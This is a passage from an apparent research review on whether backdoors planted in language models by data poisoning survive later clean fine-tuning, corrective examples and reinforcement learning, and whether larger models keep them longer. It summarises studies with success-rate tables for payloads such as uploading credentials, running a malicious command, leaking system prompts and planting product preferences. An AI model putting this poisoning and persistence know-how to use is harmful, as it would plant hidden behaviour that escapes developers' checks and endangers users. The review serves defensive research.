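If pretraining used one trillion tokens and alignment used 100 million, the model would get worse on the alignment data about 10,000 times as fast as on the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring more.

The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, so it ignores their order. In practice, alignment comes after pretraining, and a small dataset can have a large effect if it comes last. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation.

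To test resistance, they saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, then trained each checkpoint on text written by another. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's text gave a lower loss than the reverse, although the smallest gap was only 0.1719 against 0.1721. They take this as evidence that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. The earlier checkpoints may also have written more predictable text, which would lower the loss even if the models had no tendency to return to their pretrained state.

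The rebound test is more convincing. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models with the most positive training started with higher scores than the others but ended with lower ones. Starting higher could explain a larger drop, but not a lower final score.

The claim that rebound increases with size is based on three Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models' performance fell faster at first and more slowly later. This is weak evidence of elasticity, because a model that simply learned faster from the negative examples would show the same pattern. The abstract says that elasticity increases with model size, but the limitations section leaves quantitative analysis to future work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*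 (2026) restates the size claim and builds on the same framework.

Ji and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. More pretraining made the initial fall faster. Since developers usually train larger models on more text, the effects of size and pretraining could add up.

Elasticity could make a backdoor either more or less persistent. A backdoor planted in pretraining is part of the behaviour that the model drifts back towards, so it might return after safety training had suppressed it. But in the theorem, a dataset's influence depends on its size. If 250 poisoned documents count as a separate dataset, they have much less influence than 100 million tokens of alignment data, and the model should lose the backdoor before it loses the alignment. Ji and colleagues' experiments did not include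 backdoors, so they can't show which reading is better.

### A simple model of learning and forgetting

A small calculation shows how forgetting determines whether the poison count or the poison share matters. It is an illustration and not a fit to any experiment. Suppose that each poisoned example adds 1 to a backdoor's strength, each clean training step removes a fraction f of that strength, and the backdoor works once its strength reaches 200. If n poisoned examples are spread evenly over T steps, the strength at the end is about

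strength = n × (1 − e^(−fT)) ÷ (fT)

| Fraction lost per step (f) | Training steps (T) | Strength from 250 examples | Examples needed to reach 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 10,000 | 249 | 201 |
| 0.000001 | 200,000 | 227 | 221 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 158 | 316 |
| 0.0001 | 200,000 | 12.5 | 4,000 |

With slow forgetting, twenty times more training raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about 20, so the attack's success depends mainly on how many there are. With fast forgetting and long training, the model loses most of what it learned from the early examples, and only those from roughly the last 10,000 steps still contribute much. The formula then reduces to n ÷ (fT), and since n ÷ T is the poison share, success depends on that share. The near-constant number of examples needed in pretraining looks more like slow forgetting.

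The same calculation can separate fast learning from slow forgetting. Suppose that three models train for 10,000 steps with 250 poisoned examples, and then for another 10,000 steps on clean data alone:

| Model | Strength after poisoning | Strength after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, f = 0.0001 | 158 | 58 |
| Learns twice as much from each example | 316 | 116 |
| Forgets a tenth as fast | 238 | 215 |

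The fast-learning model looks the most vulnerable right after poisoning, but its backdoor stops working during the clean training, while the slow-forgetting model keeps its initially weaker backdoor. If larger models do forget more slowly, clean data will dilute the poison less during training and remove less of it afterwards, because both effects depend on the forgetting rate, f.

Forgetting probably slows over time. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain a poisoned Pythia model on clean data, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. A logarithmic decline is as large between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The success rate is not the same as the strength in this calculation, but the slowdown suggests that f shrinks over time. An estimate of f from the first few steps would then exaggerate how much the model forgets later.

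The calculation also assumes that clean training weakens the backdoor only through gradual forgetting and includes no examples that contradict it. If each corrective example removed as much strength as a poisoned one adds, fifty of them would take the model that forgets more slowly from 238 to 188, below the threshold, even if it forgot nothing. A model that learned twice as much from each poisoned example would presumably also learn twice as much from each corrective one.

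Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made it answer in German, then cut the attack success rate to below 30% by fine-tuning it on 100 German questions with English answers. These examples contradicted the payload without containing the trigger, so a developer could write them without knowing the trigger, but would need some idea of what the backdoor does.

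## How later training weakens a backdoor

Developers rarely know that a model has a backdoor, so the training that weakens one usually has some other purpose. It may use ordinary clean examples, examples that happen to contradict the payload, or reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour. For the cooking assistant that rhymes when asked about an invented vegetable, these might be more recipes in prose, requests in verse answered in prose, or rewards for recipes that work. None of this training mentions the vegetable, but the prose answers to requests in verse come closest to correcting the rhyming.

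### Clean data without the trigger

A training step makes the answers in the current batch more probable. If no prompt in the batch contains the trigger, the step affects the backdoor only as a side effect. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this side effect using the backdoor loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the payload when the trigger is present. A strong backdoor has a low loss. After one small step on clean data,

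change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (g_backdoor · g_clean)

where η is the learning rate and each g is a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients are orthogonal, the backdoor stays as it was. If they point in partly opposite directions, the product is negative and the clean step weakens the backdoor. If they partly agree, the same step strengthens it.

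The small side effects of clean training steps can add up. If the payload starts with a probability of 99% and each clean step raises the backdoor loss by 0.001, the probability falls to about 5% after 3,000 steps. Real gradients change during training, so the decline may not be this steady.

Souly and colleagues measured how later training weakened a backdoor that made the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch to German. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, which is only a little more than 1% of the model's full pretraining. The success rate fell slowly, and how slowly depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data. In one of the three cases it fell faster than in another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so a short test can be wrong about which of two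 backdoors is more persistent. Souly and colleagues don't draw a general rule from these results because they had only three cases.

They also poisoned a copy of Pythia near the end of pretraining and then completed the remaining steps on clean text. The clean training made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, some similar but wrong triggers also set it off. Near-trigger accuracy, the share of these wrong triggers that don't activate the backdoor, soon recovered to almost 100%, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. The learning rate was at its lowest at this point, which probably slowed the fading.

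Clean fine-tuning had a stronger effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Here the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and all the poisoned examples came at the start. After 100,000 harmless examples, or about 3,100 training steps, the attack success rate was near zero regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

One reason may be that this fine-tuning changed the model a great deal. In a separate test, training on 1,000 unpoisoned examples cut Llama's accuracy on easy science questions from 95% to 50%. Some of that drop came from the answer format, because the model had learned to reply in free text and the test required a letter. Even so, a developer who wanted to keep the model's abilities would probably train it more gently, which might leave more of the backdoor in place.

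Zhan and colleagues studied a developer who turns someone else's model into a coding agent. The supplied model had a backdoor that made it upload a file of credentials when it read a particular comment in the code. The developer fine-tuned it for 3,000 steps on 5,000 records of agents fixing bugs successfully, and then used reinforcement learning. These are the attack success rates on 100 prompts containing the trigger:

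| Parameters | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor in all three models, but these percentages may not hold even in a similar experiment. When Zhan and colleagues split the same kind of data differently between attacker and developer, the backdoor still worked 49% of the time after fine-tuning in the 3-billion-parameter model and 40% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model.

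More training on the same clean data had little further effect, with another 3,100 steps taking the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 17%. From there, 800 more steps on the same records left it at 16%, while 3,100 steps on new records brought it down to 2%. One possible reason, based on the equation, is that the model had by then gone through the original records about ten times and probably fitted them well, which would make the clean gradient and its side effects small. However, the new records were also of a different kind, showing failed attempts to fix bugs, and the model trained on them for almost four times as long, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the data being new.

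### Examples that contradict the payload

The most direct way to correct a backdoor is to train the model on ordinary prompts that contain the trigger, paired with normal answers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes this as overwriting and distinguishes it from plain fine-tuning on clean data. Overwriting requires the developer to know the trigger. A developer who knows only the payload can instead use examples like the German questions with English answers that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's German backdoor.

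In that experiment, Souly and colleagues started with two copies of the model, one fine-tuned on 90 poisoned examples and the other on 180, each in a dataset of 10,000. Training on 50 to 100 of the contradicting examples, roughly as many as the poisoned ones, greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it completely. Removing Llama's backdoor had taken far more harmless examples, but the two results are not directly comparable because the model and payload were different.

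The same kind of data worked even better on Pythia. After 250 steps on 2,000 contradicting examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 general instructions and answers.

Souly and colleagues call this "simulated alignment", because answering in German stood in for harmful behaviour and answering in English for safe behaviour. This setup made the correction unusually direct, since the backdoor had a single payload and every corrective example opposed it. Real safety training covers many kinds of harm, and its developers do not choose examples to counter a backdoor they do not know about. The GPT-3.5 backdoor may also have been easy to undo because, as Souly and colleagues think, OpenAI's service probably stores fine-tuning in a small number of weights.

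Ordinary safety training contradicts some payloads much more than others. Souly and colleagues report that in the pretraining experiments of Zhang and colleagues (2024), backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not survive standard post-training, whereas those that made it write gibberish did. One would expect this if contradicting a payload weakens the backdoor, because safety data contains many harmful requests followed by refusals but little that would discourage gibberish after a strange string.

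The malicious command that Hu and colleagues planted is more like the gibberish in this respect. Their backdoor survived post-training even though the data included examples of safe answers. They suggest that clean post-training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting what it learned about the trigger.

The trigger also affects how likely a developer is to train against a backdoor by accident. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, studied backdoors triggered by events that occur after the model's training, which are mentioned in a whole class of ordinary text. If a developer later fine-tunes the model on safe answers to questions about recent news, some of those questions will contain the trigger, and the training will correct the backdoor directly. A rare string would almost never appear in such data.

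### Rewards for good behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the attempts at a task that earn higher rewards, so it can discourage a payload only if the payload appears in some of those attempts. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the backdoored agents never uploaded the credentials when the trigger was absent, so there would have been no uploads to penalise during training without the trigger.

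The reward may not penalise the payload even when the trigger is present. Zhan and colleagues rewarded an agent for fixing the bug, with partial credit for a fix similar to the correct one. An agent that uploaded the credentials and then fixed the bug would have received the full reward. Rewards could correct the backdoor more directly if some tasks contained the trigger and the grader penalised the upload.

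The reinforcement learning changed the attack success rate in the main test by at most one percentage point, or one prompt out of 100. When the trigger came as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate rose from 6% to 12% in the 30-billion-parameter model and stayed at 2% or below in the two smaller models. With the other division of the data, the rate rose from 51% to 70% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Zhan and colleagues do not know what caused the increases or whether they would happen again. They also cite *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks but left the backdoor about as strong as before.

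This reinforcement learning stage was fairly mild, lasting 150 updates, compared with 3,000 in fine-tuning, at a learning rate at most a hundredth as high. The 7-billion-parameter agent went from solving 6.7% of a set of software problems to solving 9.0%, the smallest did not improve, and the largest got slightly worse. The largest was already a poor agent before this stage, because planting the backdoor had cut its score from 33.7% to 6.7%. These runs alone therefore can't show that a backdoor would survive reinforcement learning that changed a model substantially.

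Hu and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because their reinforcement learning greatly improved the agents' accuracy on command-line tasks. In their 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor triggered by ordinary text worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The backdoor triggered by a rare string worked on 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% at the same stages.

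Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works could hide some weakening of the backdoor. If the chance of success on each try fell from 20% to 10%, the measured rate would fall only from 99.9% to 96.6%. The rare-string results are more informative because their rate, near 10%, is far from 100%. They show at most a modest decline.

### When a success rate of zero is misleading

A test can miss a backdoor that still works. If the payload appears for none of 100 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper confidence limit). Testers who always take the model's most probable next token, as Zhan and colleagues did, will also miss a payload whose first token ranks second. The model might produce that payload regularly in normal use, where developers often sample from several likely tokens.

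The prompts may also be in a form the model has not yet learned, as with Hu and colleagues' base models. A developer who tested only those models could have concluded that the poisoning had failed.

Even a large test with suitable prompts measures only behaviour. If the payload no longer appears, later training may have erased the link between trigger and payload, leaving the model much like one that never saw the poison, or it may have suppressed the link, leaving most of what produced the payload in the parameters. The success rate of Pythia's German backdoor could have reached zero in either way. The corrective examples may have broken the link to the trigger or taught the model to avoid German in general. Asking the model for a German translation without the trigger would be a simple check. If it could no longer write German at all, the zero success rate would be little evidence of whether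 the link remained.

Relearning is a more general test: if a backdoor is only suppressed, a few poisoned examples should restore it faster than they would create it in a clean model. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tried this on a half-billion-parameter model. They edited the weights of the adapter that held the backdoor until the attack success rate was zero, then trained the model on five poisoned examples. They did the same to models that had never been poisoned.

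| Starting model | Before retraining | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, then edited | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Never poisoned | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Never poisoned, but fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples | 0% | 0% | 41.7% |

All three models scored zero at the start, but only the edited one had the backdoor after a single pass over the five examples. Its average loss during that pass was 0.40, compared with 2.27 for the ordinary clean model, so it already assigned the payload a much higher probability. Most of the other editing methods that Fu and Gao tested gave similar results. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found the same pattern in models that also process images, where the backdoor regained a high success rate after as few as 50 poisoned examples.

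The result of such a test depends on when the models are compared and which clean model is used. After two passes, the edited model and the ordinary clean one both scored 100%. The clean model with harmless fine-tuning learned the backdoor more slowly, so a fair comparison needs a never-poisoned model that has had the same later training. Fu and Gao's main test used only 12 prompts, and they studied weight edits, so their results don't show how often ordinary training leaves a backdoor suppressed.

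Measurements inside the model can add to this evidence. Fu and Gao compared the adapter's output with and without the trigger and tracked how much of the original difference remained after editing. When 58% remained, the backdoor returned fully in one pass, but when 12% remained, it did not return at all in that pass. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also measures both the attack success rate and the model's internal activity on the trigger words. Any unusual word will change a model's activity somewhat, so the right comparison is again a model that was never poisoned.

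The backdoor loss can also reveal a payload too improbable to show up in a test. If a treated model gives the payload a probability of one in 10,000 after the trigger and a comparable clean model gives it one in a billion, neither will probably produce it in 100 prompts. The treated model nevertheless retains some of the link between the trigger and the payload.

Removing a backdoor can also damage other behaviour. Kim and colleagues found that the internal activity linked to the backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model overlapped with the activity involved in refusing harmful requests. Deleting only the activity linked to the backdoor made the model more willing to give harmful answers. The attack success rate does not measure this damage, but refusal rates on prompts without the trigger would reveal it.

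## Whether larger models keep backdoors longer

To show that larger models keep backdoors longer, researchers must measure the backdoor's success rate at each model size both before and after clean training. A larger model may have a higher success rate after clean training only because it learned the backdoor better in the first place. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors planted during fine-tuning survived safety training more often in larger models. Experiments with other payloads, and with poison in pretraining, have had mixed results on the effect of size.

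### Four payloads after the same amount of pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, 0.1% of these tokens were poisoned, so each size received 100 million poisoned tokens. The smallest model trained on about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 14. Clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training then turned the models into assistants that refuse harmful requests.

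Each poisoned model received one of four payloads. Most of these only make sense in a conversation, so Zhang and colleagues measured success after post-training and gave only examples of what the base models did. Their results therefore can't show how much of each behaviour the models lost during post-training, only how much was present afterwards.

When triggered, the poisoned models wrote gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, even after post-training. Rates this close to the maximum could hide a size trend, so the lower doses are more informative. At every size, poisoning 0.01% of the pretraining data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%. The backdoor also clearly survived at 0.001%, or one million tokens. Zhang and colleagues saw no pattern that model size clearly explained. Souly and colleagues, however, report that their own pretraining attacks did not survive post-training. One possible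 reason is that their largest dose of gibberish poison was about 840,000 tokens, slightly below one million.

An attacker could use the prompt-copying payload to steal the confidential instructions that a company gives its chatbot. The score is the share of the prompt that reappears, in order, in the best of ten answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the backdoor with a hand-written request that tries to make an unpoisoned model reveal its prompt. In the 604-million-parameter model, the backdoor leaked slightly less than the hand-written request, but in larger models it leaked more. This was the only payload with a clear size trend. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may pick up malicious patterns more readily during pretraining. If so, the trend would reflect better learning rather than slower forgetting.

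After post-training, the trigger did not consistently make unsafe answers more common, according to an automatic safety check. Zhang and colleagues had taken the harmful requests in the poison from the same public dataset they used for safety training, so this training opposed the backdoor unusually directly. The trigger still often made the models write incoherent text, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were not capable enough to give a coherent harmful answer. If so, the low rate of unsafe answers partly reflects a lack of ability, and a more capable model might have kept a working backdoor.

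**False beliefs and product preferences.** This poison had no trigger and covered 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model gave a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to the opposite one. The poisoned models still favoured the attacker's answers after post-training, again with no clear pattern by model size.

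These results are weak evidence that size makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 models, one for each combination of seven poison settings, five sizes and three training stages, so they apparently did not repeat any run. Chance could therefore have hidden a moderate trend. They also note that their models had only about 5% of the usual training for this design, and that this may have obscured an effect of size.

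### The trend in command-line agents

Hu and colleagues found a much stronger size trend in their command-line agents. Their three models follow the design of Qwen3, an open model family, and all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, the poison share of 0.1% was about 500,000 short documents.

In the clean post-training, supervised fine-tuning made five passes over about 135,000 examples, half of them terminal commands, plus 15,000 safe answers to harmful requests. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks. Hu and colleagues then tested each trigger on about 1,000 new prompts. Models pretrained without poison never produced the malicious command.

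Hu and colleagues trained three models for each combination of size and trigger. They give the mean, lowest and highest result, from which the middle one follows by subtraction, to within a few tenths of a point. These are the success rates after all post-training:

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries, mean | The three runs | Single try, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5%, 8.2%, 30.6% | 0.7% |
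| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4%, 47.8%, 83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9%, 93.5%, 96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3%, 2.3%, 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8%, 7.7%, 20.0% | 1.8% |

Average scores rise with model size for both triggers, but runs of the same size vary a lot. With the ordinary-text trigger, every 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than every smaller one, but the highest-scoring 0.6-billion model beat the lowest-scoring 1.7-billion one. With the rare string, scores for neighbouring sizes overlap, and the lowest score among the largest models was only slightly above the highest among the smallest (3.8% against 3.6%).

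With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model was about 73 times as likely as the smallest to run the command on a single try, but only 7 times as likely to run it at least once in 32 tries.

Hu and colleagues also wrote the poison a second way, which worked far less well. With the ordinary-text trigger, the final success rates in 32 tries were 0.0%, 0.3% and 3.2% from the smallest model to the largest. They describe success as rising steadily with size in every configuration, but with the rare string all three rates were 0.0%.

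### Better learning or better survival

To check whether larger models retain the backdoor better, as Hu and colleagues suspect, one can follow the success rate from stage to stage. These are the means for the ordinary-text trigger, again counting a success if any of 32 tries worked:

| Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
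|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

Nearly all of the size difference was present by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Over the two later stages combined, the smallest model kept 92% of its success rate, the middle one 93% and the largest all of it. With the rare string, they kept 68%, 59% and 80%. The largest model lost the least, but this accounts for very little of the sevenfold gap in the final rates.

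The effect of supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because it may weaken the backdoor while also revealing it by teaching the model the chat format. The smallest model's 14.2% could therefore come from a weak backdoor that fine-tuning left intact or from a strong one that it mostly removed.

In the separate runs, one 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.0% before fine-tuning and the other two scored about 4% and 1%, but all three scored at least 83.8% afterwards. The score before fine-tuning therefore does not reliably indicate how strong the backdoor is.

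In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, every run scored at least 3.0% before fine-tuning, but one scored only 0.2% afterwards. Fine-tuning must have suppressed most of the visible backdoor in that run. The larger models had no comparable loss. This fits Hu and colleagues' explanation, although it is only one run, and its success rate was low to begin with.

A better test would use plain text, which base models can already continue, and measure the probability each model assigns to the payload after the trigger, before and after every stage. If all three sizes started with the same probability and only the small ones lost it, the large models would clearly be better at keeping the backdoor.

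Small models may also retain a backdoor but have trouble acting on it. The attack succeeds only if the agent responds to the trigger with the malicious command, in the right place and without errors. This shouldn't take much skill, because the command is always the same, and the 3-billion-parameter agent that Zhan and colleagues backdoored directly in fine-tuning started with a success rate of 100%. But Hu and colleagues' smallest model has only a fifth as many parameters. Fine-tuning the backdoor directly into that model would show whether it can produce the command reliably.

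Like Bowen and colleagues, Hu and colleagues used the same learning rates at every model size. This may have made the larger models learn more from the poison, but it could equally have made them lose more of the backdoor during fine-tuning, so the overall effect is unclear.

### Equal training per parameter, and lower doses

In the main experiments, pretraining fell from about 167 tokens per parameter in the smallest model to 25 in the largest, which may have left the smallest with less room for the backdoor. Hu and colleagues also trained a few models on amounts of data that grew with their size, from 15 billion tokens for the smallest to 40 billion and 100 billion for the others. This gives each about 24 or 25 tokens per parameter. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the success rates in 32 tries were:

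| Parameters | Poison share | After supervised fine-tuning | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.07% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.025% | 30.1% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Attack success was highest in the mid-sized models. Each result comes from a single run, and the poisoned share of the training data fell as the models grew, so this does not refute the main trend of success rising with size. It does show that the trend may depend on training every model on the same amount of data.

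The middle model's result is also surprising because it was higher than that of any model of the same size in the main experiment. Those three models trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents and ended at 0.3%, 2.3% and 9.4%. The middle model trained on 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and shorter training may have left more capacity for the backdoor. But shorter training did not have this effect in the smallest model, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

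Hu and colleagues also tested smaller doses in the largest model, using the rare string and the full 100 billion tokens:

| Poison share | Poisoned tokens | At least one success in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The model with a share of 0.1% was the best of the three in the main experiment, so the table exaggerates the drop. The three models' average, 10.5%, is a fairer starting point. Hu and colleagues attribute the slightly higher rate at the lowest dose to chance, since each lower dose had only one run.

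A faint backdoor survived even at the lowest dose, since the agent ran the malicious command only when the trigger was present and never on the same tasks without it. The dose of 500,000 tokens is close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor that produces gibberish in models of every size they tested, before any post-training.

These low-dose results come from one model size, so they can't show whether large models have a greater advantage when there is little poison. The nearest comparison is a 0.6-billion-parameter model that scored 0.1% after training on 15 billion tokens that included 2,500 poisoned documents, the same number as in the lowest dose.

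### A preference that larger models lost

In experiments by Graf and colleagues, clean fine-tuning removed more of the planted preference for a company from larger models than from smaller ones. They tested five model sizes and three proportions of poisoned data for each of three pairs of companies. For each pair, they held out 20 question-answer pairs from the poisoned data for testing.

The test compared the probability of an answer that favours the attacker's company with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. This test requires much less skill than writing a command, so a small model is less likely to fail it for lack of ability. The clean fine-tuning was two passes over conversations and safety examples, without preference training or reinforcement learning.

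Each cell in the table gives the shift towards the favoured company before and after fine-tuning, in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size and stage. The percentage in brackets is the share of the shift that remained after fine-tuning.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0, then 1.8 (60%) | 9.5, then 5.5 (58%) | 18.6, then 7.4 (40%) |
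| 150 million | 4.7, then 3.1 (66%) | 16.0, then 5.3 (33%) | 20.1, then 5.6 (28%) |
| 260 million | 6.5, then 4.2 (65%) | 15.1, then 2.9 (19%) | 19.6, then 4.9 (25%) |
| 709 million | 11.1, then 1.5 (14%) | 17.6, then 2.7 (15%) | 20.7, then 0.9 (4%) |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2, then 2.3 (21%) | 18.7, then 3.3 (18%) | 19.0, then 2.6 (14%) |

At the highest share of poisoned data, the shift before fine-tuning was between 18.6 and 20.7 points at every model size. The proportion of that shift that remained after fine-tuning fell from 40% in the smallest model to under 15% in the two largest, even though the larger models were trained on more poisoned data.

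Graf and colleagues repeated the 0.1% experiment with the poison in two other text formats and found similar declines. The shift after fine-tuning fell from 8.1 points in the smallest model to 2.2 in the largest with one format, and from 9.0 points to slightly below zero with the other. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although small differences between neighbouring sizes may mean little.

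At the lowest share, the shift before fine-tuning grew almost fourfold with model size, from 3.0 to 11.2 points. After fine-tuning, it was 1.8 points in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest, with a peak of 4.2 at an intermediate size. The largest model kept a much smaller proportion of its preference than the smallest, but a user who asked either model to compare the two companies would have seen about the same amount of bias.

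A change of format could account for some of the loss. Graf and colleagues tested the base models on questions in the same format as the poison, and the fine-tuned models on questions in a new chat format. If larger models distinguish formats more sharply, a preference learned in one might carry over less well to the other. Fine-tuning would then seem to have removed a preference that the models still had in the original format. Testing the fine-tuned models in both formats would show whether this happened.

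Hu and colleagues' scores for their base models probably understate what the models had learned, while Graf and colleagues took theirs from the most favourable format. This difference alone could make backdoors seem to emerge during fine-tuning in Hu and colleagues' study and preferences seem to fade in Graf and colleagues'.

### Repeated fine-tuning of small models

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in finished models instead of during pretraining. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. The models' task was to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and the backdoor made them respond with a fixed sentence declining to answer. The researchers then trained the models on clean examples of the same task.

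The paper compares several ways of planting the backdoor. This table gives the attack success rate for three of them, before and after the clean training:

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain poisoning | 100%, then 70% | 87%, then 4% | 46%, then 0% |
| A stronger form of poisoning | 100%, then 91% | 100%, then 77% | 100%, then 4% |
| Direct editing of the parameters | 69%, then 48% | 49%, then 53% | 53%, then 54% |

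Plain poisoning worked less well on the larger models from the start, and clean training then removed more of the backdoor from them. The backdoor kept 70% of its original success rate in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 4.6% in the 1-billion model and none in the 1.5-billion model. The largest model also lost the most with the stronger form of poisoning, even though all three started at 100%. This suggests that the larger models' weaker start doesn't fully explain the plain-poisoning result, although a backdoor that barely works is probably easier to remove.

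Direct editing gave the opposite result, with only the smallest model losing part of the backdoor and the other two keeping all of it. Editing parameters is not data poisoning, but the result shows that the effect of size can reverse depending on how a backdoor is inserted. Cui and colleagues' own attack stayed at 100% at every size after the clean training, so it can't show a size trend.

The pattern did not last either. Cui and colleagues then trained the models on programming and mathematics, mixed with additional clean examples of the original task. After this, the stronger form of poisoning worked 15% of the time in the smallest model, 29% in the middle one and 17% in the largest. The largest model partly regained its backdoor, even though this training data contained no poison.

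Attributing any of these differences to size would be risky. The largest model has only three times as many parameters as the smallest, and the middle one comes from another family. The triggers also differed in length, with 3 tokens in the smallest model, 15 in the middle one and 10 in the largest. Comparing models from one family, with the same trigger at every size, would remove the last two problems.

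### Why the results disagree

The four studies differ in almost everything that could affect persistence:

| Study | Payload | Stage of poisoning | Later clean training | Parameters | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, copying the prompt, harmful answers, false beliefs | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training | 604 million to 7 billion | More copying at the end, otherwise no clear trend |
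| Hu and colleagues | Running a fixed command | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | 0.6 to 4 billion | Higher success at the end |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company, no trigger | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Smaller part of the preference kept |
| Cui and colleagues | Fixed sentence declining to answer | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on the same task, then on others | 0.5 to 1.5 billion | Less kept at first with two kinds of poisoning, more with direct editing |

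Part of the disagreement arises because "keeping" a backdoor can mean either retaining a large fraction of its original effect or still having a high success rate after clean training. Suppose clean training cuts the success rate from 20% to 15% in a small model and from 90% to 50% in a large one. The small model has kept 75% of its backdoor and the large one only 56%, but the large one is still over three times as likely to produce the payload. Graf and colleagues could measure the fraction of the backdoor that remained, while Hu and colleagues' informative results are mostly success rates after fine-tuning. Larger models could therefore have lost a larger fraction of their backdoors in both studies. This can't explain the whole disagreement, because at the two higher poison shares Graf and colleagues' largest model also ended with a smaller shift than their smallest.

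Whether the later training affects the poisoned behaviour could explain more. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, clean training taught the agent to use a terminal but probably contained little about the trigger. Cui and colleagues first trained on the same task they had poisoned. The preference Graf and colleagues planted affects answers to ordinary questions, so learning to answer questions in a new way could easily disturb it. If larger models learn more from each example, they would also adapt more fully to clean training, losing the behaviours it affects and keeping the others.

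The experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who also planted preferences between companies, don't entirely fit this explanation. Graf and colleagues reused three of their company pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the preferences survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear decline as size increased. The decline that Graf and colleagues found may therefore stop at larger sizes, or depend on the fine-tuning data they used.

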